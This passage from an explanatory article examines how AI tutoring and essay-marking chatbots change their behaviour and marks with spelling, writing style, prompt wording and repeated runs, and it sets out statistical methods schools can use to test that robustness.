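| **Average number of these six failures per conversation** | **1.406** | **0.489** |

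The average fell by 65%, which is impressive for a change that needs no new model and no work from the teacher. But most of the improvement came from shorter replies and fewer questions. Skipped steps, the most common failure in real use, fell by only about a quarter.

With the wrapper, the chatbot gave the answer away too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%. The wrapper did not target this failure. With 100 students in each group, the increase could be chance, but Liu and colleagues suspect that telling a chatbot to ask less makes it more likely to answer sooner. Given how unrestricted answers affected the high-school students' exam results, a teacher might not accept that trade-off.

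The study didn't measure learning, and its participants were paid to play a role. It also didn't test whether the wrapper makes a chatbot less sensitive to small changes. Repeating the requirements before every reply might help a tutor keep to its lesson when a student's message is garbled. But the wrapper also adds a lot of text to the prompt, and nobody has tested whether the wording of that text matters.

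Most teachers don't use the protection they already have. Playlab has a setting that discourages direct answers, but only 8.3% of the 217 chatbots had it switched on, and only 22.9% of those that reached their intended users. Some of the chatbots without it didn't need it, because they were built to answer questions about a syllabus or help a colleague plan a course.

### Human teachers vary too

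Even if all four premises are true, a chatbot may still be no worse than a human teacher. Teachers get tired, misread questions, make typing mistakes and explain the same idea better on some days than others. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) reports a blind comparison of written tutoring in which the human tutors' replies contained typos, missing capitals and grammatical errors. The paper suggests that these errors may have made them seem less engaging, and concludes that language models can perhaps perform some tutoring roles as well as people.

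People also judge students by how they use language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research that found native English speakers saw non-native speakers as less intelligent and less trustworthy, and other work that found similar bias among US teachers. A chatbot that treated second-language writers slightly worse might still be fairer than some teachers.

This is a good argument against banning chatbots for being inconsistent, but a poor reason to leave the inconsistency alone. A teacher's blind spot affects that teacher's students, who will have other teachers, whereas a weakness in a popular model can affect the same kind of student in thousands of classes at once. A teacher who can't make out a message is also more likely than a chatbot to ask what it means. But a chatbot's weaknesses are much easier to study, because a researcher can send it the same question a thousand times with different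 spelling, which would be impractical with a teacher.

The most helpful study would give human tutors and current chatbots the same student messages, with and without the errors, and then test what the students have learned, but no such study seems to exist.

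## Marks that change with spelling, style or instructions

Students usually can't reply to a mark as they can to a tutor that has misunderstood a message. If a model takes two points off an essay for its style, the lower grade may affect whether the student gets a place on a course or what class of degree they receive.

A mark can change for three reasons even when the student's knowledge stays the same:

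- The student writes in a different style, for example with more slang or spelling mistakes.
- The teacher changes the marking instructions.
- Nothing changes, but the model marks the work again.

Penalties for style affect the same students every time. New instructions can raise or lower the marks of a whole class, while marking the same work again changes them more or less at random.

### Style penalties in essays

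Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with spelling and grammar mistakes, once in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, mark the 60 originals and the 180 altered answers out of 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise spelling, grammar or informal language.

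The altered answers lost these average numbers of points:

| Subject and change | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Essays, non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Essays, spelling and grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics and programming, average size of change | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The last row averages six results per model. Of these results, only Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing in mathematics is hard to explain by chance. Llama deducted an average of 0.35 points from informal mathematics answers, but the deductions varied so much that a few answers probably lost several points and most lost nothing. It deducted around two points from nearly every informal essay.

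Jadhav and colleagues, who tested two models from 2024, conclude that instructions can't prevent the bias. But they didn't test the models without the instructions, and the penalties might have been even larger without them. Some of the penalty may also be for content, because it is hard to rewrite an essay in slang without weakening its argument a little, and no independent human marked the altered versions.

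The automated marker in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* hardly reacted to spelling mistakes. Students describe how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel in a group project. GPT-5 models check the answer for particular features, such as a way of resolving the conflict, and a separate formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. This may leave less room for style to affect the score than asking a model for one overall mark, although the newer models could also explain why spelling mattered so little. Adding an empty stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental still raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28.

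In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 real psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. They also measured 33 features of the writing, such as vocabulary, length and errors. These features and the university an assignment came from together explained 11% of the variation in human marks but 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks. Longer, more complex sentences went with higher marks from the models but not from the humans.

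Some of this gap is expected, because many people marked the assignments and their habits add variation that no feature of the writing can explain. The result is also only a correlation, but it suggests that the preference for a certain style isn't limited to older models or invented essays.

### Short answers and younger writers

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from eight studies in which models marked schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten reading and science questions. Each result is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human markers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

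Models agreed with humans less on reading questions than on science questions. Agreement between human markers on a question did not predict how well a model would mark it. One question asked for a character trait of a girl in a story, with a supporting detail. Human markers had a kappa of 0.968 with each other, but the best specialised system reached only 0.734 and GPT-4 0.495. Hardy found that models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as traits, although the first is a passing emotion and the second is an action. These errors come from misapplying the marking scheme and have little to do with spelling.

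Hardy offers an explanation for why young writers might be at a disadvantage. The younger children are, the less their writing resembles the text that models learned from, and their spelling by sound, like a typo, can produce unusual tokens. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary may split a child's spelling into many fragments, while one with a very large vocabulary will include rare tokens that the model hardly encountered in training. The combined results fit this explanation, since agreement tended to be highest with medium-sized vocabularies.

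However, the evidence for it is thin. The pattern was clear in only some versions of the analysis, and Hardy warns that the effects of tokenizers and model families are hard to separate. The analysis also didn't compare younger with older children, or answers with and without misspellings. It is a reason to test a marker on children's spelling, but it doesn't show how many marks children lose because of their spelling.

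The evidence about the wording of instructions is similarly indirect. For several questions, agreement varied more between studies and training methods than between models, perhaps partly because the studies used different prompts. GPT-style models did worse than older designs that read a text in both directions, but many of the GPT-style results came from prompting alone, while researchers had trained the older designs on answers marked by humans. Hardy adjusted for the training method, but this is difficult because the two kinds of model were mostly trained differently. The newest models in the data were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini.

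Hardy also ran a small experiment in 2024 with a Khanmigo tool that drafts education plans for children with special needs. Hardy entered the same details for three imaginary children, who differed only in ethnicity, and tried 27 arrangements of extra spaces for each. This produced 69 distinct, usable plans, whereas repeating an entry unchanged returned the same plan. These plans are legally binding in the United States, so an accidental space could have affected the support a child received.

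### When spelling should count

Whether a marker should take spelling into account depends on what the teacher wants to assess. In a spelling test, "becos" is a wrong answer, and a model that recognises the intended word and gives full marks has marked it incorrectly, even though the same tolerance would be right in a biology test.

Essays often fall in between. All three universities in the psychology study include style, structure and presentation in their criteria, so their markers may legitimately reward good writing. The school-leaving exam in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) has one category for punctuation and another for spelling and word forms. Marking spelling separately limits how many marks a student can lose in that category and lets the teacher see how many were lost there. Spelling or style may still influence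 the other categories, as the essays that lost marks despite explicit instructions suggest.

A model may mark spelling inconsistently even when spelling is part of the mark. Hardy had ChatGPT mark a third-grader's story out of two points for spelling, punctuation and grammar. The story got one point when the prompt described the student as "White" and none when it described the student as "Black". The feedback mentioned "several" errors in one case and "numerous" errors in the other. Hardy ran each prompt only once, in May 2024, so the difference could be chance. A teacher would probably also run each story only once, and so wouldn't see that the mark could have been different.

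### Changing the marking instructions

Corsi and colleagues tested 27 versions of the marking instructions on about a fifth of the assignments. The versions combined three choices:

1. The model received no marking criteria, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full criteria.
2. It received no information about the usual distribution of grades, the distribution itself, or the distribution with a warning that models tend to give too many middling marks.
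3. It had to give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

This is how far the models' marks typically were from the human marks, in points out of 100 (the measure gives extra weight to large errors):

| Model | Best instructions | Worst instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 9.5 |

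The gap for Gemini is about a third of a degree class. Including the full criteria, as a careful lecturer would, increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points and didn't help either of the other models. The grade distribution helped Claude and Gemini but lowered GPT-5.4's marks, which were already too low. The warning about middling marks helped none of the models and made Claude slightly less accurate.

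The best instructions also differed between universities. Gemini did best without criteria overall, but at Cambridge it did best with the full criteria. Only 27 Cambridge assignments were available, so the full criteria may have come out best there by chance.

Most of these changes alter the meaning by adding information or a new procedure, so a change in the marks isn't necessarily a sign of brittleness. Each option also had only one wording. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) isolates wording and order better. In the test it describes, GPT-4o-mini marked texts using the original criteria, the same criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Marks tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the text of the criteria than with one that first converted the criteria into a fixed scoring specification. The difference was smaller when the criteria were short and simple.

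It is debatable whether reordering the criteria is a harmless change. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat typos, newlines and synonyms in the instructions as noise that a reliable marker should withstand, but they regard a reordered set of criteria as effectively a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. That is a sensible precaution for a teacher. Using the same instructions for a whole class at least treats its students alike, but a check of last year's instructions may not apply to a version tidied up this year.

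### The same work marked again

A model may give the same work different marks from one run to the next, even when its instructions stay the same. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write data science projects for a task from a third-year statistics course and mark them against 26 criteria. When the same model marked the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. All three scores matched for only 12% of projects.

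The average difference was about 2 points for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave three identical scores unusually often (33% of projects), but mainly because it gave so many projects full marks.

A four-point difference in score can be larger than the effect of a serious mistake. Alexander introduced errors into one good project, one at a time. Replacing its main finding with a wrong one lowered the average score across all the models from 95% to 92%. A student who corrected such a mistake might therefore see the score fall because the second marking was stricter. In the main experiment, about half of the score changes after the last revision were no bigger than the marker's own variation.

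The psychology assignments gave steadier results. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 of them five times at temperature zero. Claude's and Gemini's marks hardly varied, and almost every assignment stayed in the same degree class. GPT-5.4 put 13% of assignments in more than one class. Alexander used the models' default settings and added up 26 separate scores, which may explain why the marks in that study varied more.

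Marks can also be stable without being useful. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five older models mark 67 Italian university essays three times each. Claude 3.5's average score for every essay was between 28 and 30 out of 30. When marks are this close together, a tiny change can reorder the whole class, and the models' rankings of the essays agreed only weakly from one marking to the next.

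Switching to another model usually changes the mark much more than having the same model mark the work again. In Alexander's experiment, all seven models marked the same first drafts. For a given writer's drafts, the highest average mark from any model was typically 28 points above the lowest. Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose marks were erratic, the models mostly agreed on which projects were better.

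### How much human markers disagree

Human marks vary too. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units, where 1 would mean identical order and relative spacing of marks. In their own data, the best single model for each university had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. The best model was therefore comparable to a second human marker at Cambridge, but at or below the bottom of the human range at the other two universities.

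A correlation doesn't show how many points separate two marks, but a rough conversion is possible. If two markers have the same average and the same spread of marks $s$, and their correlation is $r$, then

$$\text{average gap} \approx 0.8 \times s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If marks have a standard deviation of 9 points out of 100, as at Cambridge, correlations of 0.93 and 0.47 imply that two human markers differ by about 3 and 7 points on average. Repeated markings by one model differ by almost 4 points, which is within that range. Llama's penalty for informal essays is well above it, at 1.9 points out of 10 (equivalent to 19 out of 100). The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the style penalty always lowers the marks of the same kind of student, whereas differences between human markers often go in either direction.

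GPT-5.4's average error at Cambridge, 5.0 points, was also within the human range. However, a low average error can be misleading, because a marker who gives mostly middling marks is rarely far off for a typical student. Across the three universities, the combined mark from all three models was almost 12 points too high for assignments that humans had marked below 50, and almost 12 points too low for first-class ones. A 10-point difference between two assignments in the human marks shrank to about 3 points in the models' combined marks.

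Consistent marking doesn't guarantee agreement with humans either. Alexander compared the models' marks with those that teaching assistants had given 56 real student projects. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent marker on repeated work, gave marks that were on average 48 points out of 100 lower than the teaching assistants' marks. Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points lower on average, but they correlated least with the teaching assistants' marks. The models had no record of whether each project's code ran, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

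### Averaging several markers

A common remedy is to have several models mark the work and take the average, much as universities use second markers. This works well if their errors are independent, because one marker's generosity will often cancel out another's severity. If the errors are related, less of them cancels. For $n$ markers whose errors each have a typical size $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ with each other, the typical error of the average is

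$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose each of three markers is typically off by 6 points. If their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging their marks reduces the error to 3.5 points. If the correlation is 0.75, the error only falls to 5.5, and the average of even a hundred such markers would still be off by 5.2.

Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the errors of their three models, after allowing for the human mark. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, against the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging the three models' marks was therefore no more accurate, within the margin of error, than using the best single model at any of the universities. It did give some protection against choosing a worse model, since the best one differed between universities and a lecturer wouldn't know in advance which it was.

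Errors that all the models share need a different remedy. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. This correction was based on assignments that humans had already marked. Stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks worked less well, because it also magnified the errors in individual marks.

If one model's marks for the same work vary randomly between runs, the average of four runs will vary half as much as a single run. Averaging won't remove a penalty for slang that occurs in every run. Adding a second model may not remove it either, since both Llama and Qwen penalised informal essays most.

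Alexander recommends using at least two leading models and running each at least twice. That would reduce the effect of chance and expose some disagreements, but two models that agree can still be wrong. In the psychology study, the three models agreed most with each other at Manchester Metropolitan, where their marks were furthest from the human ones.

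## How to test a chatbot for robustness to small changes

A teacher can measure how robust a chatbot is to small changes by making the changes deliberately and counting the failures. For example, the teacher could check whether the biology tutor still follows one rule from its instructions, "Ask one short question and wait for my answer", which a test of correct answers alone wouldn't cover.

### Origins in software testing

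This method is called metamorphic testing. The computer scientists Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know in advance. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks that the outputs are related in the right way. For example, the sine of 1.2 equals the sine of π − 1.2, so someone testing a program that computes sines can compare its outputs for these two inputs without knowing the correct value. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong.

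In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied similar thinking to language software in CheckList, a method and a tool for writing tests. CheckList has three types of test, which would look like this for the tutor:

- **Minimum functionality test.** A simple case with a known right result. A student says hello, and the tutor should explain one idea and ask a question.
- **Invariance test.** A change that should make no difference. The tutor should still wait if the student misspells a word.
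- **Directional expectation test.** A change that should affect the result in a known way. If the teacher deletes the rule about waiting, the tutor should wait less often.

Koyuturk and colleagues took their 2023 invariance test from a study by Tan and colleagues, who had adapted it from CheckList. The original version requires the same output before and after the change. That works for software that labels a tweet as positive or negative, but two good replies from a tutor rarely match word for word, so the tester has to decide which part of the behaviour must stay the same.

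### What counts as waiting

It is best to write the standard down before running anything, so that nobody adjusts it after seeing the replies. The tutor's message could pass if it meets three conditions:

1. It asks the student exactly one question.
2. It doesn't answer that question.
3. It doesn't praise, correct or mention an answer that the student hasn't given.

Some cases need a decision in advance. "Take your time" after the tutor's question is harmless, but whether a hint is acceptable depends on the lesson. If the student has just asked a question, the tutor should probably address it before asking its own.

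The tester should also count serious and minor failures separately. Asking two questions in one message is a nuisance, but inventing a student's answer defeats the purpose of the lesson. The failure categories in *EduWild* are a good source of further rules to test.

### Real messages from students

The test needs messages like the ones students send, including one-word answers and "idk". The easiest source is the chatbot's own records, but there are limits on using them. The Department for Education's product safety standards for England, *Generative AI* (2025), require companies to get permission before they collect or store pupils' work for commercial purposes, including product improvement. If the pupil is under 18, a parent or guardian must give it. A school that tests its own tutor has no commercial purpose, but data protection law still applies, so it should at least remove names and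 other personal details.

A real message with mistakes in it is especially useful because the tester can correct a copy of it, and the two versions then differ only by mistakes that someone really made. For example, the tester can compare "becos theplant neds lite", as a student typed it, with "because the plant needs light".

If there are too few real messages, a program can add the mistakes. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) used four kinds of error from a 1993 study of spelling among 11- and 15-year-olds: an extra letter, a missing letter, two swapped letters and a letter from a neighbouring key. It put errors into one, two, four or eight tokens of each question and made five random versions at each level. Romanou and colleagues used AugLy, a free programming library, but a tester using it should set a much lower typo rate than theirs to match the students' own messages.

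### Making and checking the variants

Both the teacher's instructions and the student's messages need variants:

| Where | Change | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Padding | Ask one short question and wait for my answer. | The same, with a newline at the end |
| System prompt | Rewording | Ask one short question and wait for my answer. | Put one short question to me and stop there until I answer. |
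| System prompt | Reordering | Be friendly. Use short sentences. | Use short sentences. Be friendly. |
| Student's message | Spelling | because the plant needs light | becos theplant neds lite |
| Student's message | Padding | because the plant needs light | The same, with two spaces at the start |
| System prompt | Control | Ask one short question and wait for my answer. | Ask one short question and answer it yourself. |

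The control is a directional expectation test. If the tutor still waits when instructed to answer its own question, it may wait regardless of instructions, so its good results with the other variants would not show that it follows the teacher's instructions.

Each variant should change only one thing, because otherwise a failure is hard to explain. This was a problem with the 2023 newline prompt, which also seemed to have lost a word. A few combined variants are worth adding afterwards, because Romanou and colleagues found that two changes together could do much more harm than either alone.

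A language model can write the rewordings quickly, but some of them will change the meaning. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had two small models write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 trivia questions and filtered out those that strayed from the original. One of their examples is still vaguer than the original question, which asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet. The answer is Khartoum. The reworded question asks for a "geographical location", and the model's vague answer, "Sudan's confluence", counted as wrong.

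At least two people should therefore compare each variant with its original, before seeing any of the tutor's replies, and decide whether a good tutor would behave the same way with both. Including a few deliberately poor variants helps check the raters' work. Romanou and colleagues did this with about 5% of the examples when three people rated their paraphrases, which showed whether the raters were using the whole scale. For the tutor, a poor variant might be "Ask one short question and give me time to think". It sounds much like the original but no longer clearly tells the tutor to stop, so a rater who accepts it is reading too quickly.

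Testers have to run the variants to find out which wordings fail, because models are bad at predicting this. When Razavi and colleagues had models judge whether a given wording of a trivia question would get a correct answer, the predictions were right between 47% and 52% of the time on one set of questions, about what guessing would achieve. A program trained for the task reached 66%.

### Running and scoring

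Every run should start a new conversation, with the same model, settings and trimming that students will get. It also helps to mix the originals and variants together instead of running them on separate days, so that any change the provider makes overnight affects both.

The tester should run the original prompt twice with every message. Those two sets of replies show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

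Whoever scores the replies shouldn't know which version produced them, because a person who expects the newline to cause trouble may judge a borderline reply more harshly. A colleague can remove the labels and shuffle the replies. Misspellings in the student's message would also reveal the version, so the scorer should always see the corrected message.

When there are hundreds of replies, a language model can score most of them, provided its judgments agree with those of two people on a sample. The sample should include some known failures, because if the tutor rarely fails, a model that passes every reply will nearly always agree with the two people but miss every failure.

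### Comparing pairs

Suppose the tester gives the tutor 62 student messages, once with the original system prompt and once with a newline at the end. The results might be:

| | Newline version waits | Newline version doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Original waits** | 41 | 15 |
| **Original doesn't wait** | 2 | 4 |

The tutor fails on 6 messages (10%) with the original prompt and 19 (31%) with the newline version. Of the 17 messages whose result changed, 15 got worse and 2 got better. If the newline had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the newline very probably does harm.

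Testing each version of the prompt on the same messages matters because some messages are harder than others. When a student writes "just tell me the answer", the tutor may break its rule under any version of the prompt. If such messages appeared mostly in the newline group, the newline would seem to cause more failures than it does.

### Whole conversations

A tutor that waits for the student's answer after its first question may stop waiting later. If each of its messages had a 3% chance of containing an invented student answer, a lesson with ten tutor messages would contain at least one invented answer 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The risk probably changes during the lesson, though, because each time the tutor waits, the prompt gains an example of waiting, but an invented answer also stays in the prompt and may lead to more.

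A tester can measure the effect of one misspelt message in the middle of a lesson by saving a conversation, replaying its first five messages unchanged and altering only the sixth. A change to the system prompt affects every reply, so to test one, the tester needs to run complete lessons from the start.

Testing a complete lesson requires someone or something to play the student. A fixed script ("the sun", "idk", "sugar?") takes little effort and is identical every time, but it can't respond to what the tutor asks. A language model can respond, though it may write better and be more patient than a real student. Koyuturk and colleagues planned to test each design themselves first and then with people who couldn't see the hidden instructions. That order makes sense for a school too, because the early tests catch obvious faults before students see them.

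Testing whole conversations also changes the scoring. Koyuturk and colleagues planned to divide the number of incoherent responses by the total number of utterances. By that measure, a lesson of 20 messages with one invented student answer has an error rate of only 5%. The tester should therefore also record whether each lesson contained a serious failure and the message where it first occurred. A whole lesson counts as one run in the statistics because its messages depend on each other.

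### Four ways to measure brittleness

The flip rate is the share of test items whose result changes between the original and a variant. In the newline example it is 17 out of 62, or 27%. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If every message had the same 10% risk of failure, two runs of the unchanged prompt would disagree on 18% of messages (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The flip rate therefore needs to be compared with the share of results that change between the first and second runs of the original.

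The spread is the gap between the best and worst scores across versions. It is easy to calculate but can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers two questions, getting one right only in version A and the other right only in version B. Both versions score 50%, so the spread is zero, although the flip rate is 100%.

Chatterjee and colleagues object to measures like these because they look only at whether an answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version is less sensitive than one that gives a different wrong answer each time, but their accuracy is the same. Their own measure, POSIX, uses the probabilities of the replies instead. For $N$ versions of a prompt, $x_1$ to $x_N$, with replies $y_1$ to $y_N$, it is

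$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in reply $y_j$, and the sum covers every pair of different versions in both directions. Each term compares how likely the model is to write a reply after another version of the prompt with how likely it is after the version that produced it. Averaging $\psi$ over many prompts gives the model's POSIX.

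Suppose the tutor's prompt has two versions, A and B. The reply to version A has 10 tokens, and its probability is 0.02 after version A but 0.005 after version B. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1.39, or 0.139 per token. The reply to version B has 20 tokens, and its probability is 0.001 after version B but 0.0001 after version A, a difference of 2.30 in the logarithms, or 0.115 per token. The average of the two per-token differences is 0.127, so swapping the versions changes the probability of a typical token by a factor of about 1.14.

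For Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions, the POSIX sensitivity index was 0.083 for spelling errors and 1.12 for layout changes. On open-ended requests, rewording usually had the largest effect, so a test of a tutoring chatbot should include several rewordings.

POSIX can detect a change in the model's confidence even when the replies are identical. But it doesn't measure whether the replies are good, so a tutor that confidently gave the same made-up answer every time would score close to zero. It is also laborious, since 21 versions of one prompt need 420 comparisons. The bigger obstacle for a school is that POSIX requires the probability that the model would give one prompt's reply to a different prompt, which commercial chatbots usually don't provide.

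The brittleness score in *Brittlebench* needs only right and wrong answers. It is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from how questions are worded and not from which questions they are. If $p_q$ is the share of versions in which the model gets question $q$ right, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $n$ questions, then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_q (p_q-\bar p)^2}_{\text{from the questions}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_q p_q(1-p_q)}_{\text{from the wording}}$$

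Suppose a model answers three questions in four versions each:

| Question | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D | $p_q$ | $p_q(1-p_q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 12 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The part due to wording is the average of the last column, 0.083. The other 0.167 comes from differences between the questions, because question 1 is easy for the model and question 3 is too hard. The brittleness score is 0.083 ÷ 0.25, or one third. The spread is 33 percentage points, and the flip rate is one third between A and C but zero between A and B.

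With a single run of each version, however, the same table could come from chance. A model that simply guessed at question 2, and was right half the time with any wording, would get it right in exactly two of the four versions 37.5% of the time. The solution is to run each version several times. If $p_{qv}$ is the share of runs in which the model gets question $q$ right in version $v$, and there are $m$ versions, the last part of the formula splits in two:

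$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_q p_q(1-p_q) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_q \mathrm{Var}_v(p_{qv})}_{\text{from the wording}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{q,v} p_{qv}(1-p_{qv})}_{\text{from chance}}$$

If the model always gets question 2 right in versions A and B and always gets it wrong in C and D, the whole 0.083 comes from the wording, but if it is right half the time in every version, the whole 0.083 comes from chance. With only a few runs, some of the chance variation will still look like an effect of wording.

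The brittleness score can also mislead because it is a share of the variation in a model's results. If a model answers four versions of each of 100 questions and gets only one of the 400 answers wrong, its brittleness score is 75%, because three quarters of the little variation there is comes from the wording. The model in the table gets half its answers wrong and scores 33%. Romanou and colleagues describe a similar effect in tests that have become easy for modern models. Their finding that wording accounts for about half of the variation in most open models doesn't mean that half the answers change.

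| Measure | What the tester needs | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The result for each item in two versions | Whether results got better or worse |
| Spread | The overall score for each version | Changes that cancel out |
| POSIX | The probability of each reply after every version | Whether the replies are good |
| Brittleness score | The result for each item in every version | How often the model fails |

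A school that wants to know whether its tutor waits probably needs only the failure rate of each version and the flip rate. The brittleness score is more useful to researchers who want to know what a test measures.

Developers can do much of this testing with free software. Romanou and colleagues have released the Brittlebench code as an add-on to lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation program. The add-on can alter the questions in any of that program's text-based tests. The developer of a tutor would still have to write the scoring.

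### How many runs

Three runs per version can't settle much, as the newline case showed. The number needed depends on the size of the difference that the tester wants to detect. For two versions with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and an average of $\bar p$, a standard formula gives the number of runs *per version*:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

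The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions don't really differ. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For failure rates of 10% and 30%, the two terms in the large brackets are 1.11 and 0.46. The square of their sum is 2.46, and dividing by 0.2² gives 61.6, which rounds up to 62 runs per version.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
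|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. One reply to each of 62 messages gives a better idea of how the tutor would handle a class than 62 replies to one message, which show only how it handles that message. A good compromise is to use 62 different messages and then repeat the ones that flipped, perhaps ten times each, to see which flips were chance. Pairing the messages can reduce the number needed if the same messages tend to cause trouble in both versions.

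Testing many variants makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 harmless variants and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one if the comparisons are independent. A stricter threshold for each variant solves this but raises the number of runs required from 62 to about 118. Treating the first round as a search and then retesting any suspicious variant with new messages often takes fewer runs.

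A teacher testing by hand may manage only ten runs of each version, which is enough to reveal a severe problem. If the original never fails in ten runs, a variant would have to fail at least five times for the difference to be statistically significant. A smaller difference is a reason to run more tests, and seeing no failures at all is only weak evidence that the chatbot is robust.

### When to report the worst case

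Suppose the tester tries 20 versions of the tutor's instructions. With 19 of them, the tutor invents the student's answer in 1% of lessons, and with the other it does so in 60%. The average is about 4%, but a teacher writes the instructions once for the whole class. If the teacher chose the bad wording, the tutor would invent answers in 60% of that class's lessons.

The average is more informative when the changes vary from message to message. If a student sometimes makes a typing slip and sometimes doesn't, the good and bad replies will partly balance out over the term. The worst case matters more when:

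- the same people get the bad version every time, as with a stray newline in the instructions or a dyslexic student's usual misspellings
- the failure is serious or hard to reverse, such as a wrong mark in a final exam
- the student can't see that anything has gone wrong.

Romanou and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues' argument that a model's worst performance across equivalent prompts is more informative than its average, because it is a lower limit on how well the model performs. That limit applies only to the prompts tested, though, and a student may always find a wording on which the model does worse.

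The version with the worst result also tends to look worse than it is. If all 20 versions had a true failure rate of 10% and the tester ran each ten times, there would be a 77% chance that at least one version failed three times or more. The tester should therefore run the worst version again with new messages and report the second result. A useful report would give the average failure rate, the worst version's failure rate after retesting, and the number of runs for each.

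Rare failures may not appear in testing at all. If 62 runs produce no invented answers, the true rate could still be as high as 4.7% (at 95% confidence). A tester would need to run 299 lessons to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 lessons. Most schools can't do that before term starts, but they can keep checking samples of real conversations during term and give students an easy way to report a tutor that answers its own questions.

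### Retesting after an update

A provider can replace the model behind a tutor while the teacher's instructions stay the same. The new model may be better overall but handle one wording worse. The school or developer should therefore keep the messages, variants and scoring rules, and record the exact model name, settings and date of each test.

If the old model is still available, it is best to run both models on the same messages in the same week, so that their replies can be compared in pairs, as with any other variant. If the old model is gone, the new one can only be compared with saved results, and a change in how people score replies could look like a change in the tutor. Scoring some of the old replies again, mixed in with the new ones, would reveal a change in scoring.

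It also helps to set aside about a third of the messages and never use them while improving the prompt. A teacher who keeps adjusting the prompt until it passes the same 62 messages may end up with one that works for few others.

### What official rules require

The Department for Education first published *Generative AI* in January 2025 and last updated it in January 2026, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. It mentions misspellings only in the section on filtering, where the Department expects products to detect prohibited content even when it contains "common misspellings and abbreviations". A tutoring chatbot could meet that expectation and still misunderstand a misspelt question, such as one about "fotosinthesis".

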